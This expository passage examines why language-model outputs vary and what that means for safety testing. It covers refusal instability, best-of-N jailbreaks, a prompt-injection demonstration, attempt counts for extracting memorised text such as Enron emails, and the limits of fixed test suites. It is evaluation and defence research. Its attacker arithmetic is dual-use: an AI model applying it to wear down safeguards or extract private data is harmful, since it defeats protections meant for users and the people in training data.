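Both companies are defendants, and they chose which numbers to emphasise. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief that OpenAI filed on 23 October, in which the 24 cases appear again as part of its defence. The court had not ruled by then. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the court would probably decide within months whether the case, or key parts of it, should go to trial.

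Deliberate attempts produced more copying, though far less than the *Harry Potter* results might suggest. Rijo reports that the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million prompts, many to models or configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. They obtained parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each of those works. The results most likely differ because Ahmed and colleagues looked for books that models had memorised, while the publishers were suing over millions of articles, most of which probably appear on few web pages.

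The low rate in ordinary conversations comes from people who mostly weren't trying to obtain a copy, while the high recall in the experiments shows how much someone can extract by trying. The low rate is the relevant figure for a company that wants to know whether its chatbot will embarrass it in normal use. If the company has promised that nobody can extract a certain text, only the experimental result is relevant, and 20 million ordinary conversations are no evidence that the promise holds.

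The book experiments are a poor guide to how much private information an attacker could extract. *Harry Potter* appears in many copies and excerpts across the web, while a letter or medical record may appear only once, and a stranger is unlikely to know how it begins. The failure of the safeguards is more worrying, because refusals that fail after enough attempts would protect a memorised telephone number no better than a novel.

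Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect US judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting it is straightforward. By that standard, the same novel might count as copied in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced most of it on request for $2.44, but not in GPT-4.1, which produced part of one chapter after thousands of attempts.

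## Where the variation in a model's answers comes from

A language model is non-deterministic if it can return different answers to the same prompt. GPT-4.1, for example, refused a request to continue a book and later granted the identical request, even with the temperature set to zero. The variation has several sources, and only some are random choices the software is designed to make.

### Wording, updates and unpredictability

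A model's answers can vary when the same prompt is repeated (non-determinism) or when the prompt is reworded (sensitivity to wording), and people often confuse the two. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) cites evidence of both. In some studies, answers varied although the prompt, model and settings stayed the same. In others, slight changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing, changed the output a great deal. A model could be perfectly repeatable and still very sensitive to wording if it always refused one version of a question and always answered another. The essay *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* argues that this sensitivity, more than any hardware fault, causes the unpredictability that frustrates users. The best-of-N jailbreak exploits both non-determinism and sensitivity to wording, because each attempt changes the prompt and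 samples a new answer at random.

An answer can also change because the company has changed the model or the software around it. Some changes are obvious, as when Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026 and requests to it began to return an error. Others are easy to miss, such as OpenAI's filter against repeated words, which blocked prompts that had worked before. A tester can usually tell whether an update is responsible by sending the prompt many times within a few minutes. An update is unlikely to explain answers that vary within those minutes, but it is the most likely explanation if every answer before a certain day is of one kind and every answer after it is of another.

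Finally, an answer may be hard to predict without being random. Few people know the hundredth digit of pi, but it never changes. Nobody can work out what a large model will write without running it, and that would be true even if it wrote the same thing every time.

### Sampling and seeds

Sampling is the deliberate source of variation. The software makes each draw with pseudo-random numbers, which it calculates from a starting number called a seed. The same seed and token scores produce the same draw, so sampled answers can in principle be repeated.

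LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, does this. It uses the seed to generate a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token in the vocabulary, turns it into an amount of noise, adds the noise to the token's score and picks the highest total:

$$\text{chosen token} = \arg\max_i \left( \frac{z_i}{T} + g_i \right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

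With noise of this form, called Gumbel noise, the software picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. In the example of the shop's opening time, "nine", "eight" and "noon" have scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the noise at temperature 1 is 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, and the software picks "eight". With the same seed, it will pick "eight" again.

Users of the newest commercial models often can't turn sampling off, because companies have withdrawn the temperature setting. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the setting has no effect on Claude Sonnet 5. A tester who set the temperature to zero would get a sampled answer with no error message, and might think it was the only answer the model gives.

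### Why answers vary at temperature zero

With greedy choice there is no draw, so any variation must come from the scores. The scores can vary because computers keep only a limited number of significant digits and round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

$$(1230 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1230 + 4 \;\to\; 1230$$

$$1230 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1230 + 8 \;\to\; 1240$$

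In the first order, rounding removes each 4 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the two 4s make 8, which is enough to round the total up. The exact sum is 1238. Real computers work in binary, but the same thing happens in floating point, their standard format for such numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that keeping more digits makes the differences smaller but can't guarantee that they disappear.

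A model's scores come from an enormous number of such sums, so the order of addition affects them slightly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, because this makes much better use of its graphics processors (GPUs). The programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each GPU core can do a whole sum by itself. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the kernel may split one sum between several cores and then add their subtotals. This regroups the numbers, as in the example with 1230.

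Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. It therefore rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that the order of additions depends on which core finishes first. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. But each user controls only one request, and the number of other people using the service at that moment varies unpredictably for that user. This changes the rounding in the calculation, but other users' text does not leak into the answer.

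Besides batching, other methods that servers use to save time can regroup a sum. *Vosti* (2026) lists several, including processing a long prompt in pieces and reusing stored calculations for text the server has seen before. Because of this reuse, sending a prompt a second time may change how the server does the arithmetic. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) adds that a single GPU usually repeats its own results, but different types of GPU may add in different orders.

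Mixture-of-experts models can have another source of variation. These models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, or "experts", and an expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at once. According to *DiFR* (2025), the experts that process one user's token can therefore depend on what other users have sent. This changes which calculation the model performs, not just how the result is rounded.

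### How one token changes the rest

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most likely. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that they matter when two tokens are almost tied. If the leading scores are 14.001 and 14.000, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. The other token then becomes part of the text, so the model computes every later token from different text.

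Thinking Machines Lab measured this variation with Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. It asked the model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. The answers split again at later points where the leading tokens were almost equally likely.

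Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found the same pattern on ordinary requests. They ran 350 prompts through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again on a busy server, and compared the answers. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no further run of matching tokens after it. This comparison is strict, since one extra word may shift an answer out of line with the original even if the meaning is the same.

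When the wording of a model's answer changes, the substance usually stays the same. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, always with greedy decoding. The load alone changed the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B and 484 from Llama 3.1 70B, but it changed the final answer to only 33 and 16 problems, or 2.5 and 1.2 per cent. The overall scores hardly moved, with Qwen3-30B getting between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent right at every load. A stable average can therefore hide individual answers that change from run to run. This matters little for a mathematics benchmark, but if the answers that change are refusals, the individual cases matter more than the average.

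### The cost of repeatable answers

Engineers can remove this variation by writing kernels that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the size of the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 of its answers about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower because they can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. In a test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

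SGLang's developers later built on the same kernels and reported an average slowdown of 34 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the improved version from Thinking Machines Lab. In 50 trials with one set of prompts, their standard software produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode produced one. They still recommended the repeatable mode mainly for debugging and for reproducing experiments.

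Gond and colleagues pointed out that this approach also slows down ordinary requests when they are processed alongside one that must be repeatable. In their test, a server produced 845 tokens a second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh had to be repeatable, all eleven had to use the slower kernels, and the server produced only about 415. Their own system generates text at normal speed, then recomputes the recent tokens in a fixed order only for requests that must be repeatable. If the two versions differ, it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there.

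In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported a much smaller slowdown from making answers repeatable. They noticed that many fast kernels already add numbers in a consistent order and that most of the variation comes from the software that chooses between kernels. Their system fixes that choice in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two popular serving programs. The answers repeat only if the model, hardware and settings all stay the same. With a slowdown this small, speed is no longer a strong reason for companies to withhold repeatable answers, although repeatable answers can still be harmful.

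Commercial services have not generally worked this way. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes sending thousands of requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's interface. The answers mostly matched but differed at a small number of token positions. The Feynman test shows that one such difference can change everything after it.

### Variation from the rest of the product

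A user may type the same words twice without the model receiving the same input. An assistant with a memory may have stored something from an earlier conversation. If it searches the web, the pages may have changed, or the search engine may return them in a different order. The model is then answering a different prompt, so the variation isn't non-determinism in the model, but a user who sees only the chat window can't tell.

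A model's answers can also depend on which company runs it. The same open model has performed differently at different companies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* suggests that the companies format prompts differently, use different serving software, or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A service that sends each request to whichever company is available could therefore give one user answers from differently configured copies of the same model.

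Guardrails also add variation. Since August 2026, Anthropic has let organisations hold each prompt until their own security server allows or denies it, and each organisation decides what happens if that check fails. If it lets prompts through when the server doesn't respond, a prompt that was blocked in the morning could reach the model in the afternoon.

Many guardrails are language models, and a language model can give two different verdicts on the same text. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), a study of refusals, used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge other models' answers. When two answers were identical to the last character, the judge still gave them different labels in 3.6 per cent of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.4 per cent of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B. Larsen left the judge's temperature at its default of 1, which probably contributed. A guardrail with the same settings could occasionally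 let through an answer that it would normally block.

### How often refusals change

Larsen's study, first released in December 2025, measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. It covered four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The 876 prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and Larsen used them without any jailbreak. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 answers. The judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

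The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label was not the same for all five seeds at a given temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 | 19.4 |

The 7.8 per cent figure at temperature zero overstates how often the models changed their decisions, because some of the changes came from the judge. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the judge caused at least 9 of the 81 changed verdicts by ruling differently on five identical answers. The true number is probably higher, since Larsen could detect the judge's inconsistency only where all five answers matched exactly, which happened on just 17.6 per cent of this model's prompts.

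Many of the changes were also between refusal and partial help, which may not be a failure. Across all 20 answers, the label changed at least once for an average of 24.9 per cent of prompts. When Larsen counted partial help as a refusal, this fell to 11.4 per cent. That is still about one prompt in nine for which, according to the judge, a model sometimes refused and sometimes complied fully.

Larsen also measured how often a single run is misleading. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge (Llama 3.1 70B), one randomly chosen answer disagreed with the majority of the 20 for about 7.5 per cent of prompts (7.6 elsewhere in the paper). This figure combines all four temperatures. A single run disagreed with the majority at the same temperature for 1.3 per cent of prompts at temperature zero and 9.7 per cent at temperature 1.

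Larsen's method counts a single test as correct if it matches the majority result, which is a lenient standard. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies three times, a single refusal counts as correct. But that refusal would mislead a company that wants to know whether its model ever complies, so for that company more than 7.5 per cent of single tests are misleading.

Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89 per cent were unstable, compared with 22 per cent of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the models' training does not settle whether reproducing such text is harmful. The judge had only the request and the answer, so it could have counted invented song lyrics as compliance.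 The result is therefore evidence that refusals are unstable, not that the models reproduced copyrighted text. It suggests that a refusal to recite a text does not reliably predict how the model will respond next time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found smaller changes in four open models of similar size. When they repeated their tests with greedy choice, only 12 to 58 per cent of the answers came out identical, and the judge's verdict on whether an answer was a refusal changed in 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases. Their judge chose between two labels and Larsen's among three, which probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Nearly as many answers changed from refusal to compliance as the other way, so refusal rates stayed almost the same. The models in both studies are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither study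 shows how often those larger models switch between refusing and complying. GPT-4.1's behaviour in the book experiments is evidence that at least one of them did.

The results of prompt injections vary in the same way. In April 2024, Selvi demonstrated this for the security company NCC Group in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*. He set up an application that answered "Secure" or "Insecure", and typed an instruction meant to make it always answer "Secure". It first answered "Insecure", but when he repeated the same input, it eventually answered "Secure".

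Selvi doesn't say how many attempts he made, so the demonstration shows only that such a reversal can happen, not how often. It still matters for security testers, whose habits come partly from SQL injection, where one failed attempt is informative because a database responds to the same input in the same way. With a language model, one failure is weak evidence that the application resists the attack. One success can also be misleading, because a model asked for its hidden instructions may invent a plausible list. Selvi therefore advises testers to send each prompt several times and check whether any apparent success is real. Repetition should help with that check too, since a genuine system prompt will probably come out much the same each time, unlike an invented one.

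## How repeated attempts turn a small chance into a likely leak

Someone who repeats a prompt, as Selvi advises security testers to do, has to decide how many times to send it. That depends on $q$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is $1 - q$. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the others, the chance that all $n$ of them fail is $1 - q$ multiplied by itself $n$ times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

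$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1 per cent of the time. Over 90 attempts, it has about a 60 per cent chance of working at least once, although no single attempt has become more effective. Over 100 attempts, the chance is 63 per cent, not the 100 per cent that multiplying 1 per cent by 100 would give.

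To find how many attempts give a target probability $p$, set the formula to at least $p$ and rearrange it to $(1-q)^n \le 1-p$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log(1-q)$, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-q)}$$

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 90% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
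| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | about 2.3 million | about 4.6 million |

If a defence cuts the chance of a leak per attempt from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, an attacker needs to send about ten times as many prompts. That may be only a minor inconvenience if a program sends them and each costs a fraction of a cent.

### Counting the attempts needed to extract a passage

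Hayes and colleagues applied this arithmetic to discoverable extraction. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the model has a probability of at least $p$ of producing the exact continuation at least once in $n$ independent samples.

Testers can calculate $q$ for a passage without generating any text. They feed the model the true passage and, at each position, read off the probability it gives to the actual next token. They then adjust these probabilities for the sampling settings. Under top-k sampling, for example, any token outside the top k gets zero. The product of the adjusted probabilities over the continuation is $q$. The software adds logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of many small numbers can become too small to store. For the fifty-token email signature in the earlier example, $q$ is about 0.5 per cent, so 446 attempts give a 90 per cent chance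 of extracting it.

To check the method, the researchers had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages from Wikipedia. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicted.

The calculation takes little compute only for exact copies. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a fifty-token continuation has about 1.6 million variants that differ from it in one token, and more than a trillion that differ in two. For near copies, the researchers therefore suggest sampling many answers and counting those that come close enough.

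The calculation must also change for diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill in several at a time, in an order that can vary between runs. The chance of recovering a passage depends on that order, so Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, average that chance over several runs. They found that these models reproduced more training text word for word when they filled in fewer blanks at each step, but leaked less personal information than comparable models that write from left to right.

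### The passage that greedy choice missed

Greedy decoding missed the memorised passage in Pythia 12B because the model ranked one correct token second. The model ranked each of the next 13 tokens first when given the correct preceding text, so sampling had to pick the second-ranked token only once to reproduce the passage.

That gave each attempt a 16.2 per cent chance of success. An attacker needs an average of $1/q$ attempts to succeed once, which is about 6 here. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, the formula gives 13.03, so the attacker needs 14 attempts.

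Other misses were just as narrow. With greedy choice, the model wrote that a Japanese handball player competed at the 1984 Olympics, while the Wikipedia article in its training data gave the year as 1988. The model had a 9 per cent chance of producing the true text on each attempt, so 25 attempts would probably have produced it at least once. A reader who saw only the greedy answer might have taken the wrong date as evidence that the model had not memorised the article.

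Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend values of $n$ and $p$. A company might tolerate the extraction of a stock phrase in a few attempts, but not of a credit card number. An attacker can often check such a number by other means, so the right one is useful even if it came up only once among many wrong answers. The researchers suggest estimating how many prompts an attacker could afford, or a rate limit would allow, and making sure that extraction would take more.

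### The Enron emails

The researchers' main experiment used 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, a defunct American energy company. The emails are part of the Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia. Each opening and continuation was 50 tokens long, as in the usual test. Greedy testing found 1.3 per cent of the passages in Pythia 2.8B, but the maximum with sampling was 9.04 per cent. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07 and 16.07 per cent.

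Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy testing underestimates extraction more for larger models. The gap grows from 7.7 to 13.0 percentage points, but the ratio falls from about seven to about five.

The maximum exists because the researchers used top-k sampling with k equal to 40. Roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 continuations contained at least one token that was not among Pythia 2.8B's 40 most likely, so the model could never produce them with that setting. With plain sampling, every passage has some chance of being produced, so there is no such maximum. Most attackers would also extract less than 9.04 per cent. Even with 500,000 attempts per passage, only 4.4 per cent of the passages had at least a 90 per cent chance of being produced by Pythia 2.8B.

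With that many attempts, a model might produce a passage by chance, even if it was not in its training data. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails that were not in the model's training data, taken from a 2007 collection for training spam filters. The share of these emails that Pythia 2.8B had at least a 10 per cent chance of producing stayed at practically zero up to 50,000 attempts per email. At 500,000 attempts, the model had a 90 per cent chance of producing each of 0.3 per cent of the emails, compared with 4.4 per cent for Enron. The control is not perfectly matched because the two collections contain different kinds of email, but a match within a few thousand attempts is very unlikely to be luck.

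Greedy testing can also overstate the risk. If every token in a passage is the model's first choice with probability 0.9, greedy choice reproduces the passage every time, while sampling does so in only 0.5 per cent of runs. With Pythia 2.8B, sampling took about 17 attempts per passage to have an even chance of producing as many passages as greedy choice, and about 169 to be nearly certain (99.9 per cent) of doing so. A person who asks a chatbot for something once or twice may therefore see less memorised text than the greedy rates in companies' technical reports suggest.

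The choice of test can change which model looks safer. Greedy testing found more memorised Enron text in Pythia 1B than in GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. With sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts. All these models are small and several years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its answers.

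### When attempts are not independent

Attempts are independent if each one samples from an unchanged model with fresh random numbers, but other parts of a product can break that independence. If the software reuses a seed, 100 attempts may amount to one. Later attempts are less likely to succeed if the company suspends an account after several suspicious requests, and more likely to succeed if the attacker learns from each refusal. Nguyen and colleagues note that the formula may not describe such adaptive attacks.

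Some attacks also change the prompt between attempts. Best-of-N did this in the book experiments, where it needed 258 attempts for one model and 5,179 for another. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) therefore counts the number of versions of a prompt separately from the number of answers to each version. Suppose that one version in ten works half the time and the others never work. Trying ten different versions once each gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. Trying one randomly chosen version ten times gives only a 10 per cent chance, because that version probably never works. A tester who repeats a single wording may thus miss a weakness that a slightly different wording would expose.

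### Why an average success rate can mislead

The same problem arises when testers average over different prompts. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged successful. For example, every prompt in one set of 1,000 might have a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a leak, while in another set of 1,000, ten prompts have a 50 per cent chance and the other 990 have none. Testers who run each prompt once should expect about five leaks from either set, a success rate of 0.5 per cent.

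If they run each prompt 100 times, about 39 per cent of the prompts in the even set will leak at least once. In the uneven set, only 1 per cent will, and further attempts will not raise that figure. Putting an average into the repeated-attempt formula gives the right answer only if all prompts are equally risky. Otherwise, it overestimates how many will eventually leak.

Real attacks vary in how likely they are to succeed. VentureBeat reports results from the system card (a technical report on a model's testing) that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If every attack had that chance, 98 per cent would succeed within 20 attempts. Only 78.6 per cent had succeeded after 200 attempts, so some attacks must have had a far smaller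 chance than the average. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The 17.8 per cent average therefore understates the danger from the strongest attacks and does not measure the risk in a different product.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this unevenness to explain a puzzle about best-of-N. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But in tests on several commercial models, the share of prompts that had not yet worked shrank much more slowly, approximately as a power law:

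$$\text{share of prompts still resisted} \approx C\,n^{-a}$$

Suppose a model still resists half the prompts after 100 attempts on each. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, the model would resist only 0.1 per cent of them after 1,000 attempts, because one half to the tenth power is about 0.001. Under a power law with $a$ equal to 0.3, it would still resist a quarter, because the easy prompts work early and those that remain have ever smaller chances of success.

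Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears when enough prompts have success chances close to zero and those chances are spread in a particular way. Results for Llama 3 8B support this explanation. Best-of-N broke the model on all 159 prompts within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts, and the attack's failure rate fell faster than any power law with more attempts.

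### Forecasting many attempts from a few

If the spread of risk across prompts follows a known curve, testers can estimate the curve from a small number of attempts and calculate what a large number would do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under it, the relative frequency of prompts with success chance $q$ is

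$$f(q) \propto q^{a-1}(1-q)^{b-1}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ set its shape. When $a$ is well below 1, many prompts have chances close to zero. Averaging $(1-q)^n$ over this curve gives a power law with the exponent $a$. If $S_n$ is the share of prompts that have worked within $n$ attempts, the forecast for a larger number $N$ is

$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^a$$

For example, if 70 per cent of prompts have worked after 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 85 per cent.

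A simpler method puts each prompt's observed success rate into the repeated-attempt formula, but this fails for prompts that have not worked yet. A prompt with a one in 500 chance of working on each attempt will most likely fail 100 times in a row. The method then estimates its chance of ever working as zero, even though it has an 86 per cent chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

Feng and colleagues compared the methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two models and two automatic judges. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate at 1,000. The Beta method was off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the simple method by 12.04. For an attack that made small random changes to the prompts sent to GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts was 92.6 per cent, as scored by one judge. The Beta method forecast 89.4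 per cent and the simple method 77.2. This attack did worse than another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can reverse over repeated attempts.

The fitted curve describes only one combination of requests, attack, model and judge, and its shape is disputed. *Depth, Not Breadth*, a July 2026 study, found that a single Beta curve could not fit results in which some requests succeeded almost every time and many others rarely did.

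Biroli argues that the pattern is not a true power law, because the exponent changes as attempts increase. He proposes a log-normal spread, which has fewer extremely resistant prompts than a Beta curve. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate how many prompts work after very many attempts. He used data from at most 100 versions of each prompt to predict results for 10,000. But he tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion weights, and mostly altered their internal representation of a prompt, which a chatbot user can't do. Both curves can fit the first hundred attempts reasonably well, so a forecast for a thousand attempts is much more reliable than one for a million.

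A judge's errors also build up with repetition. If a judge wrongly counts 1 per cent of harmless answers as successes, 100 harmless answers have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A judge that only looked for the usual words of refusal counted at least one success for every request. A stricter judge, which also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing, did so for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or irrelevant. But neither judge had found any success when the model answered each unaltered request in the main test, so the stricter result is still evidence that a model can refuse a request and yet have a real chance of complying on another attempt. Testing for an exact match of fifty tokens is much less prone to this kind of error.

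### Rare outputs in ordinary use

A chatbot with many users makes a huge number of attempts without any attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that companies typically test models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the models answer billions of requests a day. If request $i$ has a chance $q_i$ of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one such output among $n$ requests is

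$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - q_i)$$

Suppose the average chance that a request produces a particular output is one in ten million. Someone who tries 10,000 typical requests has a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing that output, but a service that answers a billion requests a day will produce it about 100 times daily.

For an operator counting leaks across all users, the average is the right figure, even if the risk is uneven. If 100 users each send a prompt chosen at random from either the even set or the uneven set, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent in both cases. But the average is hard to measure because it may depend on a few dangerous prompts. A random sample of 100 prompts from the uneven set has more than a one in three chance of including none that leak.

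Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast how dangerous those unseen prompts will be. They measure each test prompt's chance of producing the unwanted output, however small, and track how the highest chances rise as the sample grows. With 1,000 test prompts, they can compare the riskiest 1 per cent with the riskiest 0.1 per cent, and extend the trend to the single riskiest prompt among 100,000. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000 attempts at misuse, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

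The forecasts are accurate enough for a company to know that a failure is likely, but not whether to expect ten cases or a hundred. They depend on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so a different sample could change them considerably. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

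## Why a fixed test suite cannot show that a model is safe

A fixed test suite is a predetermined list of prompts with pass criteria, which a company runs against a model before release or after each change, much as programmers test ordinary software. The argument that a perfect score doesn't prove safety has four premises: one run of a prompt shows only one of the answers the model might give, attackers use prompts that aren't on the list, the system changes after the test, and the judge that scores the answers is unreliable.

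Whether a fixed test suite can show that a model is safe depends on what "safe" means. A suite can show that a model rarely fails on prompts like those in the suite, but not that nobody will find a prompt that makes it fail. A customer who hears that a chatbot passed its safety tests may well assume that the tests showed both.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester sends the same prompt 300 times and the model never fails. The true failure rate, $q$, may be zero, but it may also be just low enough that 300 clean runs are no great surprise. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the tester rejects any value of $q$ for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The highest remaining value satisfies

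$$(1-q)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms gives $n \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05$, which is about −3. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, 300 clean runs of a prompt put the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its failure rate at about 1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker who sent the prompt another 300 times would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs of this one prompt.

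Most suites run many prompts once or a few times each. If a tester draws 300 prompts at random from a larger collection and the model passes them all, the 1 per cent limit applies to the average failure rate across that collection. The evidence about any single prompt is much weaker, since one pass rules out only failure rates above 95 per cent and three passes only those above 63 per cent.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the same rule, this result is compatible with successful attacks in up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios. A rate that high would matter a great deal to a company whose software reads thousands of web pages a day.

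The 1 per cent figure is a worst case, not an estimate, and a company with other evidence, such as results from a similar model, may reasonably believe that the true rate is far lower. A company can also calculate the chance that a model will produce one exact passage, but a harmful answer can take countless forms, so testers usually have to sample answers and count the harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, describes some behaviours in the company's audits as so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and calls this an inherent limitation of testing behaviour.

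### What repeated runs reveal

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a February 2026 study by the independent researcher Keita Broadwater, tested GPT-4o and three open models on 90 prompts covering 18 categories of risk. Broadwater sent each prompt to each model three times at temperature zero, as many benchmarks do, and then 100 times. In the three-run test, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1. With 100 runs, the share of prompts without any failures was lower for every model, and failures appeared in many more risk categories.

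Part of that difference is arithmetic, because extra runs can only add to the failures found. Three runs of every prompt give an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate across the 90 prompts, but they are much worse at identifying which prompts are dangerous. A prompt that fails 5 per cent of the time has an 86 per cent chance of passing all three runs, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100.

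Broadwater found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That is enough to measure common failures, but a prompt that produces no failures in 50 runs could still fail about 6 per cent of the time. Broadwater also assumes that repeated runs are independent, but warns that shared servers could make this untrue and the estimates less certain than they look.

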